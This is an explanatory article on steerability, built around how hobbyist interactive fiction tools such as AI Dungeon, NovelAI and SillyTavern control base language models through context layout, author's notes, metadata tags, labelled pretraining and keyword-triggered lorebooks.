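# Lessons for steerability research from hobbyist interactive fiction tools

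## Base language models and the tools hobbyists built around them

In interactive fiction, the reader types what a character does and the program prints what happens next. For decades, people wrote nearly all of that text in advance. In 2019, a student's game called AI Dungeon generated it with a language model, a program that computes which word is likely to come next. By February 2020, a million people had played the game. The early models did not follow instructions, so players could not just ask for a darker mood or a villain with a consistent past. Instead, players and toolmakers inserted notes into the text, looked up background facts by keyword, trained small add-ons that imitated a style, and blocked unwanted words. Researchers have worked on the same problem under the name "steerability", meaning how far a user can move a model's output toward a chosen property without unwanted side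 effects.

### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with its own number. Nick Walton, who made AI Dungeon, told Harris (2020), in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, that a language model essentially tries to predict the most likely next word from the words before it. More exactly, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

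p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called temperature. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the token with the highest logit. For example, if the only possible tokens are "door", "window" and "piano", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent at a temperature of 1, and about 92, 7.5 and 0.6 percent at 0.4.

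The tool then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Most tools trim the list of tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In *AI Dungeon 2 model*, lukasstraub2 recommends a temperature of 0.4, a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 40 for the 2019 game's model. In the example above, the door is the only option left with these settings. However, Walton told Harris that GPT-2, the model behind the game, repeated itself badly, especially at low temperatures.

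The tool adds each chosen token to the end of the text, then runs the model again to get the next one. The text the model receives on each run is its context, which can hold only a fixed number of tokens. *2019*, in 50 Years of Text Games, a history of the genre, points out that GPT, unlike an ordinary game, kept no separate record of characters, places or belongings. Once every mention of a sword has dropped out of the context, the model has no information that the sword exists.

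### Why an instruction becomes part of the story

*Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test language models for reasoning, uses the term "base model" for a model that has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. This stage does not specifically train the model to obey commands.

To take an invented case, a story ends with a woman named Mara closing a cellar door behind her, and the user types on the next line: Make the scene tense. A base model might well continue:

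> "That's all the director ever says," Mara muttered, and went back to her mark.

The model has turned the request into dialogue and the cellar into a film set. This is consistent with the books and web pages it was trained on, where a command in the middle of a story is usually somebody speaking. The user would have done better to type "The handle turned, very slowly, from the other side," because tense prose tends to follow a sentence like that.

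Real base models behaved in much the same way. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting the pattern of "text on a random webpage". In Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with a question about the capital of Germany, as a quiz sheet would.

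Instruction tuning changes which continuation is likely. Developers train the model further on pairs of requests and good responses, set out in a fixed format. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that if every training example has "User:", then a question, then "Model:", then an answer, the model learns that an answer comes after "Model:". It is still predicting tokens. Later models have a system prompt, a reserved slot for standing instructions, which relies on the same kind of training.

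OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and made the result, InstructGPT, the default on its commercial service in January 2022. People wrote sample responses and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI then trained a second model to predict those rankings and tuned GPT-3 to score well on its predictions. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They also preferred InstructGPT when GPT-3 was given an opening text meant to put it into an "instruction-following mode". The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the result concerns everyday requests more than long fiction.

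The extra training used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of the original training, and OpenAI thought it mostly "unlocked" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to elicit by wording alone. If that is right, a base model could already write the tense scene, and hobbyists needed to find text, or some other method, that made such a scene a likely continuation.

### The tools and their models

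Walton built the first AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019, using the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The game offered players a menu of generated actions, most of them nonsense. That November OpenAI released the full GPT-2, which was more than ten times larger. Walton fine-tuned it (trained it further) on multiple-choice stories from the site ChooseYourStory and replaced the menu with a box where players could type anything. The new version, AI Dungeon 2, drew 100,000 players within a week of its December release and ran up $50,000 in bandwidth charges in three days. In mid-2020 Latitude, the company Walton founded with his brother, added a paid model called Dragon, based on GPT-3. Dragon's players were among the first to notice that a model solves problems better when it writes out the steps.

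Rival tools needed models that anyone could run. EleutherAI, a volunteer group formed on a chat server to replicate GPT-3, supplied them. EleutherAI (2021) recounts that the group released two GPT-Neo models in March 2021, after leaving them in storage for months because it assumed nobody would much care, and followed them with the larger GPT-J. By May, a free program called KoboldAI let people write with GPT-Neo in a web browser. KoboldAI's instructions (2021) explained how to import saved adventures from AI Dungeon, which suggests that its first users came from there. NovelAI, a subscription service for writing fiction, launched on 16 June 2021, according to its *Celebrating 3 Years of Imagined Worlds* (2024). SillyTavern began in February 2023 as an offshoot of another program, TavernAI. It provides only an interface, which users connect to whatever model they like, and they write "character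 cards" describing whom they want to talk to.

The term "base-model control" is only partly accurate for AI Dungeon and NovelAI. AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade* mentions fine-tuning on the game's own data, so even Dragon was not plain GPT-3. NovelAI's *Models* and a later KoboldAI guide describe the origins of the other models in this table.

| Model | Starting point | Further training | Kind |
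|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon 2 (2019) | GPT-2 | ChooseYourStory stories | Story-tuned |
| AI Dungeon's Dragon (2020) | GPT-3 | AI Dungeon data | Story-tuned |
| KoboldAI's "Generic" models | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, OPT and others | None | True base |
| KoboldAI's Janeway-6B | GPT-J | About 2,210 ebooks | Story-tuned |
| NovelAI's Sigurd (2021) | GPT-J | 300 million tokens of NovelAI's training | Story-tuned |
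| NovelAI's Erato (2024) | Llama 3 70B Base | Hundreds of billions of tokens, then a storytelling dataset | Story-tuned |
| NovelAI's Xialong (2026) | GLM-4.6, an instruction-tuned model | Storytelling dataset | Story-tuned, from an instruction-tuned model |

Training on stories does not teach a model to follow requests, so most of these models would still have put Mara on a film set. But the training does steer them before the user types anything. KoboldAI warned that its Adventure models relied so heavily on the word "You" that, outside the game mode, they would write the player's actions. The Generic models could do everything the others could but needed "much more handholding".

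Training on stories can also teach a model to follow a narrow set of commands. One KoboldAI model was trained on interactive fiction in which the player's actions begin with "> You". A line such as "> You open the door" works as a command in that model because the training stories follow such lines with the result of the action. They have no similar pattern for an instruction like "Make the scene tense". A control that works in NovelAI or AI Dungeon may therefore work partly because of the fine-tuning, so KoboldAI's Generic models are a better test of what a base model will do.

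The term "base model" has also become looser over time. VentureBeat, covering a 2026 release by the company Arcee, reported that developers typically introduce instruction data in the later phases of pre-training. Arcee published a checkpoint from before those phases as a purer base model. A base model from 2026 may therefore respond to a bare request better than GPT-J did, and a hobbyist's finding from 2021 may not hold for it.

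Style is part of the reason writers stayed with such awkward models once instruction-tuned ones existed. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared model-written texts with human originals on several measures of style. In English, a base version of Llama 3.1 came out best overall, while an instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 gave some quite different texts nearly the same style. NovelAI similarly advertises Xialong as giving "genuinely different outcomes on retries", unlike models trained with reinforcement learning, which shows what the company thinks its customers miss.

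### A thousand words of visible story

Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2* (2019) reported that the first AI Dungeon gave GPT-2 the opening prompt, the last block of story and the player's last action on each turn. Latitude later widened this to the last eight exchanges, but AI Dungeon's *What happened to Worlds and World Info?* told players that the model could process only about 1,000 words at a time. Early NovelAI models had a context of 2,048 tokens, perhaps 1,500 words of ordinary English, and anything the tool inserted counted toward that limit.

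So control began with choosing the text the model received. AI Dungeon's *Reference Glossary* calls this "context manipulation", meaning that the interface changes the text before it reaches the model. AI Dungeon put background facts and the player's Memory, a text for details that always matter, at the beginning. It put the Author's Note, a short text about the story, a few sentences before the end. The player saw an unbroken story without these insertions, and each word of background left room for one less word of recent story in the model's input.

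AI Dungeon's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?* describes a later version of this budget. Instructions, notes, the summary and the player's last action can normally take up to 70 percent of the context. About a quarter of the remainder goes to keyword-triggered facts, half to the story so far and a quarter to retrieved memories. With a context of 4,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens of notes and instructions, the model would receive about 1,500 tokens of story, close to what players had years earlier, but with more supporting material around it.

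Contexts have grown since then. NovelAI's grew from 2,048 tokens to 8,192 in 2023 and is 28,672 with its current models, enough for a long short story but not a novel. Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon* still calls context length "a real, unavoidable constraint", partly because longer contexts cost more to run. AI Dungeon also warned that even when a fact was inserted into the context, the model would not always mention it or repeat it correctly.

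### Where a control acts, and how to judge it

The hobbyists' controls and the researchers' differ mainly in where they enter the process.

- **Text in the context.** Author's notes, memory, keyword-triggered facts and system prompts all work this way. Anyone who can type can use them.
- **Trained vectors in the context.** Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of such vectors that correspond to no actual words; someone finds them by training while the model itself stays fixed.
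- **Next-token probabilities.** The tool changes the logits just before sampling. In the earlier example, adding 1 to the logit of "piano" makes it as likely as "window", and banning "door" takes it out of the draw.
- **Internal activations.** These are the numbers the model computes on the way from tokens to logits. Adding a vector to them partway through changes the output without changing the text or the model's weights.

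Four questions apply to all of them.

1. **Does the property appear?** One tense scene proves little, since sampling is random and the model might have written it anyway. Players also saw a flattering selection. AI Dungeon's *How are AI responses generated?* explains that the service ranked several outputs, showed the one it judged best and often kept the rest as retries. A fair test compares many outputs with the control and without it.
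2. **Does anything else change?** A note asking for tension may also shorten the sentences, or kill off a character the player wanted to keep.
3. **Does the effect last?** An effect can fade while the control is still in place. It can also outlive the control, because tense paragraphs already in the context make further tense paragraphs likely.
4. **Does it survive a change of model?** Sometimes it fails outright. When *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tried chat-formatted prompts on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the output was gibberish, because that version had never learned what the special chat markers meant.

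## Author's notes and metadata tags

Interactive fiction tools let users keep text in two places in the model's context. The memory goes at the top, and the author's note goes a few lines above the end. Many NovelAI users put bracketed labels in them, such as a genre or a star rating, because the company trained its models on stories that had the same labels.

### How a tool builds the context

NovelAI lets users inspect and change each step. According to NovelAI's *Advanced Settings*, the memory, the author's note and the story itself all have the same settings, and the tool combines them roughly as follows:

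1. The tool works out how much room it has, which is the maximum context size minus the length of the text it is about to generate.
2. It reserves tokens for each piece of text, up to a number the user sets.
3. It inserts the pieces one at a time, starting with the one that has the highest "insertion order".
4. It trims any piece that no longer fits, or leaves the piece out if the user has forbidden trimming.
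5. It puts each piece at its "insertion position". Position 0 is the top of the context. Negative numbers count from the bottom, so −1 is the very end and −4 is three lines up.

Suppose the context holds 2,048 tokens and the tool reserves 48 for the output. A memory of 150 tokens and an author's note of 20 leave 1,830 tokens for the story.

Here is an invented example of everything that Erato, NovelAI's 2024 model, might receive for a short story about Mara, the woman in the cellar:

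```
[ Tags: lighthouse, smugglers, 1890s; Genre: gothic mystery ][ S: 4 ]
Summary: Mara searches a lighthouse for her missing brother, Tom.
***
Mara carried the lamp down to the cellar.
Barrels stood along the wall, and none of them had Tom's mark.
The door swung shut behind her.
[ Style: tense, sensory ]
She set the lamp on the floor.
She tried the handle, and it would not move.
On the other side, someone
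```

The first three lines are the memory, in the order that *Starting your first story in NovelAI* recommends: a header describing the story, a star rating, a summary, and three asterisks. Writers use the asterisks, called a dinkus, for scene breaks, but here they separate the background from the story. If Tom had his own entry, triggered by his name, it would be inserted after the memory. The seventh line is the author's note. The player sees only the other six lines, and the last of them breaks off on purpose because the same guide found that the model has trouble continuing from a full stop.

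After each new passage, the tool rebuilds the context. It adds the new sentences at the end and moves the note down to keep it three lines from the end. The memory stays above the story, so it gets further from where the model is writing as the story grows. This stops once the context is full, because the tool then drops the oldest story lines, just below the memory.

AI Dungeon automatically adds the square brackets around the note, and in 2023 it limited notes to 300 characters. SillyTavern's *Author's Note* describes a "depth" setting that counts chat messages instead of lines. At depth 4, the note goes before the three most recent messages. If those messages are several paragraphs long, the note could be hundreds of words from the end of the prompt.

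NovelAI also lets users put a note on a timer, a feature it calls Ephemeral Context. The entry `{+3~10,-2:The lamp is running out of oil.}` waits three steps of the story, then adds the sentence one line above the end for the next ten steps. A timed entry expires by itself, so the player doesn't have to remember to delete it. Putting an "r" after the first number makes the entry repeat, which NovelAI suggests using for a cursed object or an enemy who keeps coming back. SillyTavern has a simpler frequency setting, which can insert the note with every fourth user message, for example.

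### Whether to use the author's note at all

Guides disagree about whether to use Author's Note. In *Blip's Beginner Guide to NovelAI* (2023), Blip told new users, "Ignore Author's Note. It's a trap." Blip explained that text so close to the end of the context usually has too much influence and can make the story loop or fixate on something. Blip called this opinionated advice for beginners and accepted that there could be specific reasons to use a note. *Author's Note guide* also recommends leaving the field blank by default, but describes several uses for it.

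AI Dungeon viewed the feature more favorably. Its *What is Author's Note?* (2023) presented the note as the place for genre, writing style and tone, with examples such as "Dark fantasy-horror story. World corrupted by evil magic." A later page, *All About Author's Note*, still recommends the feature but suggests no more than three or four sentences, because with a longer note the model is likely to write about the note instead of the latest events. *NAI Chatbotting Guide* says that a note is much stronger than the same text in memory but that some users think it is overkill, and it recommends trying both.

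These guides all agree that the note has a strong effect on the next passage. Their disagreement may come partly from what else each tool offered. NovelAI users could put the genre in a bracketed header in memory, where it did little harm. AI Dungeon fed memory to the model as ordinary story text and put brackets only around the author's note, so the note was the natural place to describe the whole story. A description like "Dark fantasy-horror" also stays true for the length of an adventure, unlike "Mara hears a noise", which is out of date within a paragraph.

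Out-of-date notes would also explain the looping. One sample note in *Author's Note guide* is the sentence "Something was wrong." On every run, the tool reinserts that sentence three lines above the end of the text, however far the story has moved on. The context therefore always describes a moment of alarm that has just happened, and the most likely continuation is that somebody reacts to it. That reaction becomes part of the story and makes another one more likely. None of the guides tested this explanation, but *Author's Note guide* recommends notes written as prose for a similar reason. It says they can reinforce an emotion or atmosphere better than any other method because the model treats the thought as recent. It adds that the sentence often lands in an awkward place, and that users should delete it once the scene has changed.

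Notes do much less to change style. The same guide says that a style note usually cannot change the prose abruptly, because the existing story matters "far more". Blip likewise told users that the model would write about as well as they did. The token counts in the example above suggest why. The note has 20 tokens and the story has 1,830, and every sentence of the story is evidence of how the next one should sound. The story contains much less evidence about an event that a note might specify. Nothing else in Mara's story shows who is behind the door, so one line saying that it is Tom could decide it.

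*Starting your first story in NovelAI* suggests a sensible way to use the author's note when the situation needs to change at once. The user puts the new place or time in the note, then moves that detail to memory after a few paragraphs. By then there is little need to keep it in the note, because the story itself describes the new situation.

Models also copied notes into the story. NovelAI's *Advanced*, a page on special symbols, reports that they sometimes did this word for word and that square brackets helped to prevent it. Such copying had become rare by the time of Clio and Kayra, two models from 2023. According to AI Dungeon, brackets help because authors often used them in the model's training stories to describe something about the story, so the model learned that bracketed text was not part of the narrative.

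The wording of a note also matters. One of SillyTavern's examples instructs the model to make its next response 300 tokens long, and another states that a character is in the library. A model trained to follow instructions can use either. The statement is safer for a base model, because stories often say where characters are and very seldom mention tokens.

### Why position matters

There is direct evidence that nearby text has more influence in the kind of models hobbyists used. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) studied next-word prediction in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B. They moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so that every word they measured appeared in all ten positions. They then estimated how much each position contributed to the prediction at each layer, which is one of the successive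 stages of the model's calculation.

In the early layers, the last two words of the window accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the total, compared with the 20 percent expected if position made no difference. Their share rose with every layer, and the final layer relied almost entirely on the last word. The final layer's result is less striking than it sounds, because the model computes its prediction from the last position, and earlier layers have already carried information there. Shuffling the words into nonsense barely changed the pattern, so nearness mattered regardless of what the words were.

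A ten-word window is much shorter than the distance to an author's note, although the researchers found a similar pattern with 50 words. Their work supports the hobbyists' belief that closer text has a stronger effect, but it does not show that three lines is the best distance.

The best-known result for longer inputs comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which gave models a set of documents and a question that only one of the documents answered. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last and lower when it was in the middle. This fits the hobbyists' layout, which puts memory at one end and the author's note near the other. Later studies did not always find the effect.

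Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offered an explanation. They tested six instruction-tuned models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They put a short relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of a longer irrelevant text, and varied the total length from 6 to 100 percent of the model's window. When the text filled up to about half the window, the models did better with the passage at the beginning or end than in the middle. With longer texts, putting the passage at the beginning lost most of its advantage, while putting it at the end still helped. When the window was full, Llama 3 70B did best with the passage at the end and worst with it at the beginning.

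A long story keeps the context full, and these results suggest that memory is then in the worst position and the author's note is close to the best. But this depends on whether the tool uses the model's whole window. NovelAI, for instance, limits context according to the user's subscription. If that limit is less than half the model's window, text at the top should keep its advantage, and Blip did find that the model recalled text in memory more easily.

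Position seems to matter less for newer models when the input is short. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) tested 11 model configurations on prompts of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, about the size of NovelAI's original context. Moving the relevant items from the start to the end raised the accuracy score by only 0.022, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The proportion of relevant material in the prompt had a larger effect. That gives story writers a reason to keep the memory short before adjusting its position.

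With longer inputs, accuracy depends on what surrounds the important text. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), moving the target from the end to the middle of an 8,000-token input changed accuracy by no more than 4 percentage points when the filler was neutral. At 64,000 tokens and with a different filler, the same move lowered accuracy by 22 points (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 94 points (MiMo-v2-Flash). Across the experiments, 76 percent of the errors in the middle position matched the answer to a question in the filler, so the models had often answered the wrong question. Models may likewise confuse a fact about one character with similar facts about ten others that surround it.

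The effect of position also depends on the task. *MGAL* (2026), a test of long documents in several languages, found the usual advantage for the beginning and the end when models had to fill in a missing word or paragraph, but most models did best in the middle when the missing text was a sentence. *MGAL* proposes that this is because opening and closing sentences resemble one another, while a sentence from the middle contains concrete details that connect it to its neighbours.

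Nearly all of this research tests whether a model can find a particular piece of information. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that a standing rule is different because it applies all the time and isn't the answer to any question. A note to write tense prose is a standing rule. The retrieval results are therefore better evidence about facts in memory, such as Tom's disappearance, than about style notes.

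### Labels from the training data

The top line of Mara's context is a header that NovelAI users call ATTG, for author, title, tags and genre. It works because NovelAI's training stories used such labels consistently, so the models learned what sort of text tends to follow them. The table lists some of these labels and the models that NovelAI says can use them. Krake, Clio and Kayra came out between Sigurd and Erato.

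| Label | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Style | `[ Style: poetry ]` | Krake, Clio, Kayra, Erato |
| Knowledge | `[ Knowledge: paradoxes ]` | Clio, Kayra, Erato |
| Quality rating, 1 to 5 | `[ S: 4 ]` | Erato |
| Break between forum posts | `======` | Clio, Kayra |
| Break between forum posts | `====` | Erato |

The forum separators illustrate where the effect comes from. Forum posts are separated by six equals signs in Clio and Kayra, and by four in Erato. A user could not have guessed either number from ordinary English, and a story written for Clio or Kayra needs a different separator in Erato.

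Training also determines where a label belongs. The ATTG header came at the start of stories in the training data, and NovelAI warns that placing it lower down can cause problems with long-term memory, presumably because the model acts as if a new story has begun. Style and Knowledge labels can go in the author's note without much disruption. Style sets the form, such as an essay or a chat, and Knowledge sets the subject. NovelAI suggests combining them, as in `[ Knowledge: supernatural; Style: podcast, transcript ]`.

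Users were investigating the header within weeks of NovelAI's launch. *Story Parameters*, a guide from July 2021, describes a small test on Sigurd, one of the company's early models. Its writer gave an adult science-fiction story tags about aliens and added one sentence to set up the subject. Each time the writer regenerated the next passage, aliens came up. The writer then removed those tags, kept everything else and regenerated the passage fifteen times. Aliens never appeared, and the model usually supplied robots instead. The test involved one story and two closely related tags, and the guide gives no count of the regenerations with the tags in place. Still, the test compares output with and without the tags, and most hobbyist advice includes no such comparison.

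The guide describes tags as a gentle nudge. A "dragon" tag made dragons somewhat more likely to appear, and the model described them in more detail when they did. Capitalization could also matter, since one acronym worked with Sigurd in capitals but not in lower case.

The author field had a larger effect, but it brought in unwanted material along with the style. George R.R. Martin's name could add a Lannister to the story, and Tolkien's a hobbit. To test whether Sigurd's training had covered a particular writer, users typed the name, left the bracket open and let the model fill in the tags. The guide warns that Sigurd would also produce tags for writers who did not exist, so users had to judge whether the tags suited the real author's books. NovelAI now considers author and title the least useful parts of the header.

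The quality rating came later, with Erato. According to *sillytavern novelai*, NovelAI's own editor adds a rating of 4 by default. NovelAI found that ratings from 2 to 4 seemed most effective, even though 5 is the highest. *Starting your first story in NovelAI* describes the scale as a measure of popularity. If that is right, a rating of 5 steers the model toward whatever the most popular stories in the training data had in common, which may not be good writing.

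### Tags that users made up

Users also wrote labels that NovelAI had never trained its models on. *Author's Note guide* gives the example `[ Fact: no starships have gravity ]` and says that "Fact" did not exist officially, "but we made one up". It suggests others for the weather or a character's clothes. *Story Parameters* lists labels for cast, setting, and theme, as well as "Do", for instructions on how the story should open.

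A made-up label can still have some effect. The model has learned that brackets hold information about a story, and the word "fact" followed by a colon appears many times in the ordinary text it was trained on. But it was not trained on thousands of stories in which a "Fact" label came before prose consistent with that fact, so its response depends on how well it generalises from similar labels. *Author's Note guide* advises putting a colon after the made-up word, because without one the model may treat the bracket as part of the story. NovelAI advises that people will probably get better results without brackets outside the uses it lists, and warns of a placebo effect.

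The simplest check would be to compare `[ Fact: no starships have gravity ]` with the plain sentence "No starships have gravity" in the same position. If the two work equally well, the label adds nothing. None of these guides reports trying this.

### Research on training with labels

In September 2019, before AI Dungeon 2 came out, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) described a model built on the same principle. It had 1.63 billion parameters and always received a "control code" before the text. An ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of a text x, while CTRL learned p(x | c), the probability of the text given a code c. The training data was 140 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia, books, product reviews, news and online forums. The researchers split it into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the code for the source at the start of each one.

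The same opening words then led to different texts. After the code for horror, "A knife" became a scene with a scream and a weeping spider. After the code for reviews, it became "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well." The researchers could also combine codes. A review headed "Rating: 5.0" praised a hair product, and one headed "Rating: 1.0" called a phone case a waste of money. The model also responded to web addresses that the researchers had made up. Changing the year in an invented news link from 2007 to 2014 changed the president in the story from Bush to Obama.

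Keskar and colleagues chose these samples and did not report how often each code succeeded. As future work, they proposed replacing the single code for books with one that gave the author, title and chapter, much like the header NovelAI later used.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of labelling training text by quality. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens. A separate program scored each sentence for offensive language. Sentences inoffensive enough to pass a threshold got a token meaning "good" in front of them, and the rest got one meaning "bad". The models learned from both kinds, and the researchers started them with the "good" token when generating text.

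The researchers drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same program. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the model with ordinary training and 0.0011 for the model trained with labels, about a thirteenth as high. The labelled model did about as well on general language tests, though its output was slightly less varied. It could still be provoked into offensive replies. When another model searched for prompts that would do this, the replies kept getting worse through all ten rounds.

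They also found that labelling every sentence worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. NovelAI's header and star rating describe a whole story, so they give the model less precise information about any single passage. Models also scored better when they were trained with labels from the start than when they received labels only for the last half or the last tenth of training. NovelAI adds its labels when it trains an existing model further on stories, which may be one reason users experience tags as a nudge.

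A model trained on labeled text will also generate the labels. The appendix of *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) says that, in the tests on toxicity and personal information, the researchers set the probability of both label tokens to zero during generation. NovelAI's editor has a switch for the same purpose, called Ban Bracket Generation, which users had to turn off to have Sigurd fill in an author's tags.

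The best evidence that a label needs training comes from Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put the address of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90 percent of training, then left it out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average score of an ordinary one across ten tests while using a third less training data.

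They then invented a suitable web address for each test and gave the same addresses to both models:

| Model | Average score without an address | Average score with an address |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Trained with addresses | 56.7 | 57.2 |

The address made almost no difference to the ordinary model and improved the score of the model trained with addresses by half a point. That is a small gain, and the researchers trained each model only once. The difference was larger on a test of common sense without worked examples, where the model trained with addresses scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

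The "Fact" tag has a parallel here too. When Gao and colleagues started both models with Wikipedia's address and let them write freely, both wrote less toxic text, though the effect was larger in the model trained with addresses. Ordinary web text evidently mentions Wikipedia often enough for the address to have some influence on a model that wasn't trained with addresses. A made-up tag probably works the same way, but less strongly than a trained one.

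The researchers also replaced each address with a random string of characters, and the model learned just as well, so in training the label only had to show which documents belonged together. But users need labels with readable meanings so that they can invent new ones. The researchers could make up factquizmaster.com and expect it to produce trivia, which they couldn't do with a new random string. Similarly, a NovelAI user can write the tags "lighthouse, smugglers" without knowing whether those words ever appeared together in the training data.

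*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares web addresses, quality scores, and topics or formats as labels. These correspond fairly closely to the author, rating and genre in a NovelAI header.

Training with labels can also do harm. When Gao and colleagues used addresses throughout training, the model's average score without an address fell to 50.3. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a related problem in models trained on artificial languages. Given a short prompt and no label, a model trained with labels was worse at identifying the kind of text than one trained without them. With a longer prompt the two were about equal, because the text contained enough clues. A header should likewise matter most on a blank page, when the model has no other clues about what kind of text Mara's story will be. After a thousand words set in the lighthouse,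 the model can infer most of the information in the header from the story.

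## Lorebooks: text inserted when a keyword appears

Mara's brother Tom may appear in a story's first chapter and not again until the sixth. If the writer describes Tom in memory, the description takes up space in every chapter between. A lorebook avoids this by storing background facts in short texts called entries, each with one or more keywords, called keys. When a key appears in the recent story, the tool adds that entry to the context. AI Dungeon used to call this feature World Info and now calls the entries story cards, according to its *All About Story Cards*. *Void's Lorebook Types* (2022) described memory and the author's note as "VIP" lorebook entries because they work the same way but are always active.

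### From keyword to context

NovelAI's *Lorebook* describes the settings in enough detail to reconstruct the procedure:

1. The tool searches the latest part of the story for keys. The user sets the search range, up to 10,000 characters.
2. It activates every entry whose key it finds, plus any that the user has marked "Always On". A key such as `Tom & lamp` needs both words.
3. It looks for more keys in memory, the author's note and the active entries. Only entries with "cascading activation" switched on respond to these.
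4. It reserves tokens for the active entries, sorts them by insertion order, trims them and inserts them, just as it does with memory and the author's note. An entry can also have a token budget, which caps its length, and a position relative to its key.

SillyTavern calls its version of the third step recursion. The example in its *World Info* has one entry for Bessie, a cow who is friends with Rufus, and another for Rufus, a dog. A message that mentions only Bessie brings in both entries, because hers names Rufus. In Mara's story, Tom's entry might mention a debt to a Captain Voss, which would bring in Voss's entry too. However, NovelAI warns that the entry that started the chain may not be included in the context. The model could then receive a description of Voss with nothing to connect him to Tom.

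### Dividing up 2,048 tokens

Suppose the context holds 2,048 tokens and the tool reserves 150 for the output, which leaves 1,898. Memory takes 120 and the author's note 40. The latest passage mentions Tom, the smugglers and the lighthouse, whose entries take 180, 260 and 90 tokens. That leaves 1,208 tokens for the story, or nearly 900 words. Then a character mentions Captain Voss, and that one name inserts a 300-token entry. The story's share falls to 908 tokens, so about a quarter of the story text drops out of the context, starting with the oldest lines.

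The writer could prevent this by reserving 1,000 tokens for the story. If Voss's entry had the lowest insertion order of the four, it would get the remaining 208 tokens, and the tool would cut off about a third of the entry.

Other tools would divide the same space differently:

| Tool | Text it searches | Entries that get space first | Limit on entries | Where entries go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI | A set number of characters | Highest insertion order | Set for each entry | Set separately from order |
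| SillyTavern | A set number of messages | Always-on entries, then highest order | One limit for all entries | A chosen slot, with higher orders nearer the end |
| AI Dungeon | At least the last four actions | Those triggered most recently and often | About 25% of the space left after required text | Near the top, under the heading "World Lore:" |

"Order" therefore means different things in NovelAI and SillyTavern. In NovelAI, a writer can raise the insertion order of Tom's entry to protect it from trimming without moving it. In SillyTavern, a higher order also moves the entry closer to the end of the context, where text has more influence. AI Dungeon has no order number and sets priority automatically.

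The two tools also set different limits on how much text entries can add. *World Info Encyclopedia*, a 2023 guide by kingbri, gives SillyTavern's default limit as 25 percent of the context, which is 512 tokens here. The first three entries total 530 tokens, so SillyTavern would leave one out even before Voss came up. AI Dungeon would allow the cards about 435 tokens. Both limits keep entries from crowding out the story, but they may exclude a fact that the next sentence needs.

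NovelAI's newest models, Xialong and GLM-4.6, do not have the placement settings but offer a wider choice of activation conditions. An entry can be set to activate only while another entry is active, after a certain number of steps, or at random. SillyTavern also has a random setting, and its suggested example is an Elder God with a 1 percent chance of waking whenever a message mentions its name.

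### Wrong triggers, missed triggers and ignored facts

AI Dungeon matches keys inside longer words and ignores capitalization. AI Dungeon's *How do I manage my Context?* warns that "Em", as a key for Emily, also matches "Empire", "Gems" and "Them". SillyTavern matches whole words by default, so "king" does not match "liking". It advises users to turn this off for languages such as Japanese and Chinese, which don't put spaces between words.

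Keys also miss indirect references, so "Tom" does not match "her brother" or "he". Once Tom has been in a scene for a few paragraphs, the story may stop using his name, and his entry can drop out while he is still in the room. SillyTavern's "sticky" setting deals with this by keeping an entry active for a set number of messages. AI Dungeon recommends using the name that the story will naturally use as the key, such as "Jack" for a character called Jack Johnson.

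Adding more keys catches more mentions but causes more false triggers. kingbri gives the town of Mossford the keys "Mossford", "town" and "moss", but "town" and "moss" would also match a lot of text unrelated to Mossford. A second list of keys can narrow the rule. kingbri's entry for a character's old house requires "house" or "home" together with a word like "your" or "her", so "Let's go to your home" triggers it, but "I left your coat at home" would too.

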